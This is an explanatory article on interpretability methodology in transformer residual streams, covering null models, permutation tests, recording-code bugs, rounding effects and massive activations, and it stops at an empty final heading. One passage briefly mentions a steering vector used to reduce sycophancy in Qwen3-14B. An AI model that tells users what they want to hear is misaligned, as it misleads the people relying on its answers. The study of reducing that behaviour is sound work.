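# Telling real signals from noise, bugs and architectural artifacts in transformer residual streams

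## What a pattern in the residual stream could be

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models, split their input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes these vectors through a stack of layers before it predicts the next token. The vector at each token position, which is passed from layer to layer and updated along the way, is called the residual stream. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, spend much of their time looking for patterns in it, such as a coordinate that is always large or a direction that lines up with a topic. Some of these patterns reflect things the model learned from its training text and uses when it writes. Others come from chance, a mistake in the analysis script, or the way engineers designed and trained the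 network. These different kinds of pattern often look the same on a plot, so researchers need controls to tell them apart.

### How the residual stream works

The standard account comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A lookup table gives each token its starting vector, the embedding. The vector's width d runs from a few hundred coordinates in small models to tens of thousands in very large ones, and each coordinate is a channel. Every layer then contains two blocks. An attention block moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. It computes a second vector from the first and adds it on. For models built like Meta's Llama, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step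 in a form that simplifies to

h_next = h + F(norm(h))

Here h is the vector before the block, F is the block's computation, and norm(h) is h rescaled to the fixed length √d, so F's output depends only on the direction of h. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Since every step is an addition, the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. If block 4 adds 300 to channel 17, that 300 is still in the sum at block 40 unless some block in between adds something close to −300.

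Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancelling in 2021 and suspected that models clear out old content to free space. Cancelling can be measured by the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that what one layer adds and what the next layer adds have an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of seven open model families. If the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

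Persistence and cancellation can both mislead an analyst. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the vectors at layers 19 and 20 will usually be similar whatever the model has learned. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates how many statistically distinct states a model passes through. For models above 7 billion parameters, the estimate is less than 5% of the number of layers. The paper attributes this to correlation between successive updates, which is a property of the accumulated sum and not evidence that layers are idle. Cancellation causes errors in direct logit attribution, a method that credits each block with the effect its output would have on the final prediction if later blocks left it unchanged. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* gives prompts on which the method credits a block with content that later blocks have already removed.

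### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and patching

Most findings in this field come from four tools. They all work on activations, the values or vectors that a model computes at a given layer and token position.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. After "The keys to the cabinet", for instance, a probe might predict whether the subject is singular or plural. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on early training checkpoints could do this before the model's output favoured "are" over "is". A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available in the vector, but not that the model uses it.

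A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to something a person can name. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of how researchers accept or reject such findings, used dictionaries with eight times as many latents as the model had channels. With only 32 latents active at once, these dictionaries recovered 93–99% of the variance in the activations.

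Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour shifts. The steered activation is h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is a direction and α sets the strength. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) computes v from 100 pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". It subtracts the activations within each pair, averages the differences and scales the result to length one.

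Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on a sentence about France and the same sentence with Italy substituted, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer shifts towards France. If it does, that activation carried something the answer depends on. Ablation removes a component instead of swapping it. A null result from either method is hard to interpret, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the change.

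### Four explanations and what each predicts

A repeating pattern found with one of these tools may have any of four explanations. It may be chance, since a search over enough channels, layers and tokens will turn up something that looks striking. It may be a pipeline error, meaning a mistake in the code that recorded or analysed the activations. It may be an architectural artifact, meaning that it comes from the model's design, its optimizer or the format of the input, regardless of what the text is about. Or it may be a learned signal, which training produced because it helps the model handle the content of the text. These explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one factor and keeps the rest the same.

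| Explanation | New input text | Code rewritten from scratch | Untrained weights | A different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Fades, or moves elsewhere | Stays on the old data | Equally strong patterns turn up | Does not recur in the matching place |
| Pipeline error | Often stays, even on nonsense | Vanishes | Often stays | Follows the script to every model |
| Architectural artifact | Ignores meaning, may follow position or format | Stays | Stays if design alone causes it, vanishes if the optimizer does | Follows the design choice |
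| Learned signal | Follows the content | Stays | Absent, then appears during training | Often recurs after training on similar text |

These are tendencies, and one column is rarely enough to tell what a pattern is. A pipeline error can also go unnoticed. Oskin (2026) warns in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* that scoring sentences of unequal length in one batch without correct padding raises no error message but changes which model comes out ahead.

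The column on weights is the easiest to read too much into. Patrawala and colleagues looked for their cancelling layers in saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo 7B. They found no consistent effect after 5% of training, but by 21% it had begun to appear in the middle layers. They conclude that the mechanism is learned rather than architectural. The checkpoints rule out the architecture as the sole cause, but not the architecture combined with the optimizer. The same study also found no such cancelling in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and the researchers suspect that architecture explains the difference. Better evidence for learning is that the effect varies with the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline triggered 12.4 corrections on average and the word "sustainability" triggered 7.6. The right label is probably "learned, in architectures that allow it", and a fair number of patterns will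 need a similarly mixed label.

An artifact can also be stable across inputs and useful to the model, so it would be wrong to call only the learned signals "real". Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few channels at a few tokens, arise in large part from how modern transformers normalise their vectors. Yet Sun and colleagues found that they function much like extra built-in parameters.

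In Oskin's study, small GPT-2-type models depended on an angle that chance would also give. What attention adds to the stream sits at 75 to 96 degrees from the directions that the unembedding uses for its prediction, and we would expect almost any two unrelated vectors in a space this large to be nearly perpendicular. Oskin then took the vectors that attention mixes and rotated them 10 degrees towards the prediction, which did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. When he kept the rotation but switched off the mixing between tokens, the ratio dropped to 1.05.

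### Null models, permutation tests and p-values

The random rotation in that experiment is a null model, a stand-in that lacks the claimed structure but shares the features that could be mistaken for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, lists several ways to make one: randomise all of a network's weights, reinitialise a single block, rotate the activations at random, take a half-trained checkpoint or shuffle the labels. Each is useful for a different question. A probe that does better on the real labels than on shuffled ones has found some relation between activations and labels, but that relation may already have been present in the input tokens. He and colleagues therefore compared their probes with several others, including one that was given only the prompt's tokens, one on the model before any training, and one on random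 numbers.

Shuffling labels is the classic permutation test. The analyst computes a statistic on the real data, say a probe's accuracy, then reassigns the labels at random, recomputes it, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real data) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. It also means that with 20 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, however strong the pattern. With 100 shuffles it is 1/101. Many software packages don't add the ones. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that leaving them out understates p by roughly one over the number of shuffles and sometimes gives exactly zero, which is impossible when every arrangement is enumerated.

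The test assumes that all arrangements of the labels are equally likely under the null hypothesis. Ordered data often break this assumption. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, shuffled its concepts across the points of a grid. The shuffle destroyed all smoothness, so every concept scored more than five standard deviations above the null just because the real concepts were smooth. Text has the same problem, since neighbouring tokens tend to resemble each other. One remedy is to shift a whole series by a random amount and wrap the end round to the start. He and colleagues applied such circular shifts to measurements taken during training. The shifts keep each curve's shape and break only its alignment with the others.

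A small p-value also doesn't mean that an effect is large. Across 100,000 independent tokens, a correlation of 0.01 between a channel and some property gives a p-value of about 0.002 but accounts for only one ten-thousandth of the variance. Effect size measures how large a difference is, and it depends on the baseline. A probe may perform far better than random guessing but only slightly better than the same probe on an untrained network.

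Searching more channels produces more false positives. A model with 4,096 channels and no signal will still give about 205 channels with p below 0.05. The dead salmon in the position paper's title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put one in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in the scan that seemed to respond. They had deliberately left out the correction for testing many spots at once. The crudest such correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 4,096 channels the threshold becomes 0.05/4,096, and a permutation test needs at least 81,919 shuffles to return a p-value that small. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, had the same problem with far fewer tests. They wanted to meet a threshold of 0.01 against three null models. With 100 draws from each, the lowest possible corrected p-value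 was 3/101, about 0.03, so they increased the number of draws to 320 from each.

Passing all of these checks rules out only the nulls that were tried. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* has perhaps the clearest numbers. Its test accepted a latent if the latent fired far more often than expected before a particular next token. All 16 fake latents failed. The researchers then removed the contribution of each of the most strongly associated real latents from the residual stream, to see whether prediction of that token suffered more than prediction in general. It did for 45% of them, against 0.5% of control latents with matched activity. The association was therefore informative about a latent's causal effect, but more than half of the ablated latents showed no such token-specific effect. Some of those may have a role that the ablation didn't reveal.

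### A worked example: how large a cosine is surprising?

Suppose a researcher compares one direction in a model with 4,096 channels to 100,000 other directions, and the best match has a cosine of 0.3. Is that a high cosine?

The simplest null treats the other directions as uniformly random. If we rotate the space so that the direction of interest lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution, which is close to normal when d is large. For d = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, about 0.016. The largest of 100,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically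 a little over four standard deviations above the mean, so the best match among 100,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero, which looks far too large to be chance.

But activations do not spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions. If they occupy only about 100, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the largest chance match is about 0.4. Roughly a hundred of the 100,000 random directions would exceed 0.3, so a match of 0.3 would no longer be distinguishable from chance.

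A common measure of how many dimensions a model uses is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the activations along their principal axes. It equals d when all axes have equal variance and 1 when a single axis has all of it. It suits this problem because the cosine between two independent vectors with those variances and mean zero has a standard deviation of roughly one over the square root of the participation ratio. The extreme matches can be larger than this suggests when the variances are very uneven. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports 98 to 107 effective dimensions out of 768, averaged over the first five layers of models that trained successfully. Oskin measured about ten in the middle layers of comparable models and seventy or more at the end. With ten effective dimensions, the best of 100,000 chance matches would have a cosine above 0.9.

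Larger models vary even more. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) uses a different count, based on principal components, and finds 2 dimensions out of 4,096 at one layer of Qwen3-8B and 3,477 at one layer of OPT-6.7B. In every model it covers, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen middle-layer activations is above 0.85. This can happen even where the dimension count is high, if all the vectors share a large offset, so it is a good idea to subtract the mean before comparing activations.

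The uniform null is often too easy to reject. Patrawala and colleagues tested their cancelling layers against it and against a stricter null. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine of −0.1 between two layers' outputs is a six-sigma event if both outputs are uniformly random. Under the stricter null, which draws the two outputs independently from what each layer actually produces, a typical case of cancelling is about three sigma. Even this null treats the layers as independent, although each layer takes the previous one's output as part of its input. An intervention gave much stronger evidence than either test. When they scaled one layer's contribution up and down, the next layer's cancellation of it rose and fell nearly in proportion.

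Luo and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on steering. A vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) moved their behaviour score by 4.23. They compared it with three families of 320 random vectors each, all scaled to disturb the model equally on unrelated prompts. The 95th percentile was 2.35 for uniformly random vectors and 3.84 for vectors drawn from the eight directions in which activations vary most. They built the third family from the original sentence pairs but chose at random which sentence in each pair counted as the sycophantic one. Its 95th percentile was 4.12, and four of its 320 vectors moved the score more than the real one did. That gives a p-value of 5/321, which misses the threshold of 0.01.

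That last null may be too hard to beat. A quarter of the coin-flip vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real steering vector, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so the test was partly comparing the real vector with near-copies of itself. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of cosines between the null vectors and the real one next to the p-value. Computing the cosines takes one line of linear algebra and no further runs of the model.

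## Patterns created by the recording and analysis code

Null models and shuffled labels don't help if the code recorded the wrong numbers, because the real result and its controls then contain the same mistake. Such errors can enter at any step between the input text and the final plot. They rarely crash the script, and the code usually still returns vectors of the right size with plausible values.

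### Start tokens and padding

Many models expect a special start token before the text. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the reference page of a popular interpretability library, explains that the library adds one by default, even for models trained without it. Attention heads often attend to the first position when nothing else is relevant, and lose information about the token there. But the library adds the start token only to text, not to token IDs, so the same content passed as token IDs sits one position earlier. If a researcher passes one half of a comparison as text and the other as token IDs, the halves will differ for reasons unrelated to content.

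Special tokens at the end of a sequence can cause errors too. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, lists five bugs in its own test code. In one, the code did not stop at the token that ends the model's turn, so the answer "d1" came out as "d1user". This lowered the unmodified model's score, so any edit to the model would have looked better than it was.

Code that processes prompts of different lengths in one batch adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) averages the last eight positions of each prompt and pads on the left, so these positions hold real tokens. With padding on the right, the TransformerLens default, the same code would average only padding for any prompt at least eight tokens shorter than the longest. A probe might then score well just because one class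 of prompts tends to be shorter.

### Where the code records the activation

Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to collect activations, returns a list of hidden states containing the embedding followed by one entry per layer. For Qwen2 and Llama models, each layer's entry except the last is the raw residual stream after that layer. The last entry has already gone through the final normalisation, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* confirmed in the source code of version 5.19.0. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* warns that some models process the last hidden state before returning it. A plot of vector length by layer would show a sudden break at the end, on every prompt and in every model of this kind, and the break could easily be mistaken for a general property of transformers.

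*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) looks for signs that an answer is correct in diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many tokens at once. Its first recordings mixed raw and normalised final states, so the researchers measured both. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. For the model DiffuCoder, the best layer scored 0.842, the raw final state 0.838 and the normalised one 0.816. Comparing the raw state at the best layer with the normalised final state would therefore exaggerate the drop at the end about sixfold. Normalising each token and then averaging also generally gives a different vector from averaging first.

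A library update can also change what the code records. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that from version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Qwen and Llama models return activations directly instead of inside a tuple. Older scripts took the tuple's first element to get the activations. When applied directly to the activations, the same code selects the first prompt in the batch and drops the others. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, and that the automatic tests nnterp runs when loading a model detected it on the first day.

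### Weights that change on loading

Some libraries change the model's weights. In models with LayerNorm, each block subtracts the mean of the residual vector before reading it, so the mean never affects the prediction. TransformerLens's older loader therefore removes the mean from all weights that write to the stream, and it merges the normalisation's learned scale into the next matrix. This changes the recorded activations without changing the model's next-token probabilities. Since version 3, TransformerLens has changed the weights only when the user requests it.

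TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends rewritten weights for direct logit attribution and raw weights for matching Hugging Face's output. Mixing the two is a mistake. *Human Interventions as Labels* fed activations from rewritten weights into Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on raw activations. The researchers found the mismatch when they audited the code after seeing a reconstruction error of 8.65 alongside a normal number of active latents. The error was still 8.58 after the fix because the error measure was also broken, for a different reason. They might have discarded the fix if they had judged it by that number.

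### Rounding

Most models run in 16-bit arithmetic. The bfloat16 format keeps only two or three significant digits. The float16 format is eight times more precise but cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Rounded sums also depend on the order of addition, which on graphics processors varies partly with the shape of the batch. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations in a batch of 4 and a batch of 16.

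*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how number format and batch size affect activations, probe verdicts and generated text in three open models. In bfloat16, changing the batch size moved activations by about 1% of their length. In Gemma 3 4B, this shift was slightly larger than the one caused by switching from 32-bit arithmetic to bfloat16. Changing the format or batch size changed only 0.076% of verdicts from probes reading the prompt. Generated text was much less stable. In bfloat16, a new batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by token 20 the two runs had different tokens for 25% of inputs. Once the text had diverged, 12.9% of probe verdicts at token 20 differed between runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, a new batch size changed no tokens and no verdicts.

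*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces changed outputs to near-ties between candidate tokens, and finds that the number and type of graphics processors also affect outputs. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, a tiny error can grow sharply if it changes which sub-networks process a token.

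Very large values can also corrupt a recording. Gemma 3 4B's activations exceeded the largest value float16 can represent, and 80% of the values Khatri stored were NaN (not a number), which is easy to spot. The activations from an early layer at generated tokens were finite and looked normal, but they were just as useless because the model was choosing those tokens from invalid scores.

Rounding errors can also arise in the analysis. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) tested how closely the internal geometry of speech models matches the acoustic arrangement of vowels. They first computed cosine distances in 32-bit arithmetic. For nearly parallel vectors, these distances were around 0.000001, and subtracting a cosine that close to one from one leaves only about one reliable digit, so the ranking of the smallest distances partly reflected rounding error. Switching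 to 64-bit arithmetic changed 698 of 5,985 scores by more than 0.00001 and raised one from 0.794 to 0.891. Random-weight models, which set the study's baseline, were among the worst affected. The study's conclusions did not change, but errors in the baseline could make every trained model look better or worse than it is.

### Caches and model versions

In this work, "cache" can mean the model's stored results for earlier tokens, which save it from reprocessing them. The TransformerLens documentation warns against adding a start token to the second half of a prompt when using this cache, because the token would land in the middle of the text.

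The second is the cache, the folder of downloaded models and saved results. Developers can upload a new revision of a model under the same name. Khaous and Wisniewski found two revisions of six of their eleven downloaded checkpoints in the extraction machine's cache, and they had no record of which revision they had used. They put a dagger next to each affected checkpoint in their table of models, and next to any random-weight model built from an affected checkpoint's configuration.

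By that rule, 15 of the 27 representations in the study carry a dagger. The nine random-weight models among them are probably unaffected, because they take only settings such as layer sizes from the checkpoint. The other six are more of a concern, because they are six of the eight pretrained models that the study's main comparison sets against simple spectral features. The two revisions may well have identical weights, since an update can be as small as a new description file. Comparing the weight files would show whether they do. Khaous and Wisniewski say the missing record weakens their claim that others can reproduce the work but doesn't undermine any reported result.

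Keeping old results can help expose a bug. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a defect in its own pipeline. Correcting it changed the numbers only modestly but reversed the paper's central conclusion. The researchers had kept the old tables, so they could show that the reversal came from a bug rather than a change of mind.

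### Averaging

Two averages are comparable only if they are computed in the same way. In an early draft, Khaous and Wisniewski pooled the two sides of a comparison differently, which made an effect in one language look four times its true size. The inflated effect was plausible and in the expected direction, and it served as the draft's motivating result for six weeks.

Differences in activation size can distort comparisons between layers. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* found that the vectors in GPT-2 XL get exponentially longer with depth, on averages that exclude the start token because it behaves differently. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) corrects an earlier paper from the same research programme, which had reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. After activations were rescaled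 to a common size, late layers were only about twice as fragile. The correction leaves open whether the remaining difference is real, since rescaling equalises the size of the activations but not the shape of their distribution. Later analysis steps can also add false patterns. For example, principal component analysis can make a smooth drift look like oscillations.

### A plateau made by a short window

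In July 2026, Elie's *J-space, open models* measured how long a nudge to the residual stream keeps affecting a model's output. Elie claims no expertise in the field and describes everything on the page except a personal note as "vibe coded". Anthropic's model Fable helped design the experiments, ran them almost autonomously and wrote the article with feedback from Elie.

The experiment used the Jacobian lens, which links residual stream directions to words the model may later output. For each layer, the experiment estimated how strongly a small change at one token affects the final layer a given number of tokens later, averaged over 250 prompts in each of six models. The curves start at distance 1, so they leave out the change's effect on the final layer at its own position. The effect on the next token is at most a quarter as large.

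In sequences of 128 tokens, the effect in the middle layers seemed to level off. In a Qwen model, the effect at distance 96 was 0.56 times the effect at distance 12. This seemed to fit the idea that the middle layers hold information for later use.

But a 128-token sequence has few positions from which to measure a long distance. The code can measure distance 12 from any of the first 116 positions, but distance 96 only from the first 32. Averages at longer distances therefore come only from earlier positions. If nudges at early positions have stronger effects, this raises the far end of the curve, and a steady decline can look like a plateau.

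Elie then measured two of the models again on 4,096-token sequences, where about 4,000 positions have another token 96 places later. The Qwen ratio fell from 0.56 to 0.26. Beyond the edge of the old window, the effect in every layer declined as a power law,

effect ∝ Δ^(−α)

where Δ is the distance and α sets how fast the effect fades. There was no plateau out to a distance of about 1,500. Going from 12 to 96 multiplies the distance by eight, so a ratio of 0.26 corresponds to an average α of 0.65 over that range, and the original 0.56 to only 0.28. To explain the whole gap, the positions available at distance 96 in the short sequences would have to be about twice as influential as those available at distance 12.

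The new run used fewer prompts and only 160 target positions in each. To check these shortcuts, Elie recombined the results for all distances and compared them with the standard fits. The correlations were 0.996 and 0.987, which supports the overall measurement, though short distances have the strongest effects and probably dominate the correlations. The new run shows that the plateau depended on the window, but it doesn't prove that early positions caused it. A more direct test would go back to the short sequences and use only the first 32 positions at every distance.

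Some of the original findings held. The effect faded slowest in the early layers and fastest in the last ones. At the end of the middle layers, its strength fell by a nearly constant factor of 2.3 to 2.4 for all distances from 2 to 4,095.

### Checks that catch these errors

Rewriting the code would not have removed Elie's plateau, because a correct program would also find it in 128-token sequences. Only changing the window showed that the plateau was an artifact.

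A good first check is to reproduce the model's output. The researcher takes the recorded vector from the last layer, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding, and compares the resulting scores with the model's. If the vector was already normalised, the scores will usually be wrong. To check earlier layers, the researcher can use TransformerLens to restart the model from a recorded vector.

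Testing the tools before the experiment also helps. *Human Interventions as Labels* caught another bug by testing that different prompts gave different activations. An unfilled attention weight had made the activations identical to the last bit. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of shortcuts in physics questions, first checked extraction, patching and whether repeated runs agreed. Its test patches moved an output score by 30.55 in a Qwen model and 25.72 in a Llama model, so they were clearly affecting the computation.

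Checking activations against a second recording requires deciding how much the two may differ. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* compared activations from a model split across devices with reference activations from a single device. The mean relative difference was 0.00475, about the same as Khatri found when changing the batch size for Gemma in bfloat16. Recording the wrong layer would normally cause a much larger difference.

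Changing the precision and batch size shows whether a finding depends on rounding. The results should be compared example by example, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. At token 20, 2.76% of the predictions from Khatri's probes changed between runs, but their accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points.

Finally, the pipeline should recover an answer the researcher already knows. Khaous and Wisniewski passed their reference vowel geometry through the code meant for the models and got a score of 0.99997 out of 1. Such a test catches only errors that the test data can trigger. Synthetic data with a known decay would have exposed Elie's window problem only if its early positions had stronger effects than later ones.

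The checks themselves can fail silently. One of Khaous and Wisniewski's test suites passed because it found no test files. An easy way to test the checks is to break the pipeline on purpose, for instance by swapping two layers, and see whether any test fails.

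## Very large values at the first token

Massive activations, or spikes, are an odd-looking pattern that remains even after a researcher has fixed every bug in the recording code. They usually occur at the first token, can be thousands of times larger than typical values, and can distort almost any summary of a model's activations. Researchers know a good deal about how spikes form but still disagree about parts of the mechanism and whether models need them.

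### The 2024 study and a wider check

The term "massive activations" comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024). *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* counts a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at the same layer. A short sentence gives about 40,000 values at each layer of LLaMA2-7B, and at most four of them are massive. In one example, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2.

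In this model, the spikes always appeared in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. LLaMA2-13B had them in channels 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. Mixtral-8x7B also had them at other punctuation and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". Outlier channels, which are large at most tokens, are a separate phenomenon. In the two Llama models, none of the outlier channels had these spikes.

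These very large values hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 6% of the mean. A value of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

To find out whether LLaMA2-7B uses the spikes, the researchers overwrote them at the layer where they first appear. They set the spikes either to zero, which removes both their size and any information they carry about the text, or to their average over many texts, which removes only the information. With the spikes at zero, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it is choosing between) rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. With the spikes at their averages, perplexity stayed at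 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. LLaMA2-7B therefore depends on the spikes but gets no information about the text from them. They work like a bias, a constant that a model adds regardless of its input.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a much wider range of models. Replacing the massive activations with their average was again almost always harmless, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely. Zeroing raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5 to 26 million in Mistral 7B, from 10.9 to 110 in Falcon-7B, and only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Even within the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 6.9 to 172 in the 4B model but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in the 12B model. OLMo-2 7B had no massive activations at all. The paper found no reliable way to predict which models would break. Perplexity tended to rise most in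 models whose spikes appear and vanish abruptly, but there were exceptions.

### How a spike forms

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, published in March 2026 by a different group whose first author is also called Sun, gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. It traces spikes through Llama and Qwen models block by block, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 of 64, the feed-forward block of the second layer, writes the spike. Later blocks typically add 100 to 1,000 times less to the same channels, so the residual stream carries the spike almost unchanged. Block 62 then writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, cancelling the spike. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 writes the spike and blocks 70 and 72 cancel it.

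The feed-forward block can produce such large values because it multiplies two functions of its input:

F(h) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the normalised input, the three W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)) is close to x when x is large and positive, and close to zero when x is large and negative. If SiLU passes its input on almost unchanged, each output channel is a sum of products of two linear functions of h, so doubling h quadruples the output. In the channels that spike, a single direction s accounts for nearly all of this sum:

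F(h)_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)² = λ_k d cos²(s, h)

Here λ_k is the gain of channel k, and the last step relies on h having length √d. (The paper omits the square in this step, apparently by mistake.) In a model with 4,096 channels, a token whose cosine with s is 1/64, about what chance would give, gets an output of λ_k, while a token with a cosine of 0.5 gets 1,024λ_k.

All the spiking channels share nearly the same direction s, so they spike together. The ratios between their outputs are also fixed, because dividing one channel's output by another's cancels everything except the two gains. The four values from LLaMA2-7B fit this well, since 2,622/1,547 is 1.69 and 802/477 is 1.68. If each pair belongs to one token, one token's spike is about three times as large as the other's but has the same proportions.

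The first token lines up with s because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Every attention head therefore gives it full weight on itself, and the attention block reduces to the same linear map in every prompt. In trained models, this map pushes almost any token towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every item in the vocabulary at position 0 in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.40% and 99.93% of them spiked, though they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the items that didn't spike at position 0 were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Full stops and newlines can spike later in a text because many early attention heads make them attend mainly to themselves, much as the first token does.

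### From spikes to attention sinks

The next block normalises the vector before using it. Suppose a token in a 4,096-channel model has values of 2,622 and −1,547 in its two spiking channels and values around 0.3 elsewhere. Normalisation rescales the vector from a length of about 3,044 to 64, which reduces the spikes to 55 and −33 and a value of 0.3 to 0.006. In an ordinary token, a value of 0.3 would become about 1. Normalisation therefore removes nearly all the information about which token this was, and the next block receives almost identical input from any two spiking tokens.

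An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing the current token's query vector with the key vector of each available token. The keys of spiking tokens barely change from one prompt to the next. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this constant key than to the other keys, so the first token gets a large share of the attention regardless of its content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to one, and a sink takes the weight that would not be useful on other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens.

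Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-type models from scratch, varying the design to test whether attention sinks need activation spikes. They measured the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of the text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Training setup | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
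|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (pre-norm) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Attention blocks only | 637 | 73.9% | 10.8 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
| Trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |

The standard pre-norm design normalises a block's input but not its output, so a single block can write an enormous value. Sandwich normalisation also normalises the output. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with an S-shaped function applied to each channel separately, so a large value in one channel no longer shrinks the others. Both changes made the spikes much smiller and left the sinks in place, without raising perplexity. Training only on predictions late in the text made the spikes ten times larger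 and removed most of the sinks. Spikes and sinks usually occur together in today's models, but a model can have either one without much of the other.

The model made only of attention blocks still produced a spike of 637, so the feed-forward amplifier builds spikes efficiently but isn't required. The plain addition in the residual stream also affects spike size. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, a 2026 pilot study, tested a design that replaces the running sum with a weighted selection of earlier outputs. The average largest value fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention going to sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202.

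### Disagreements about the mechanism

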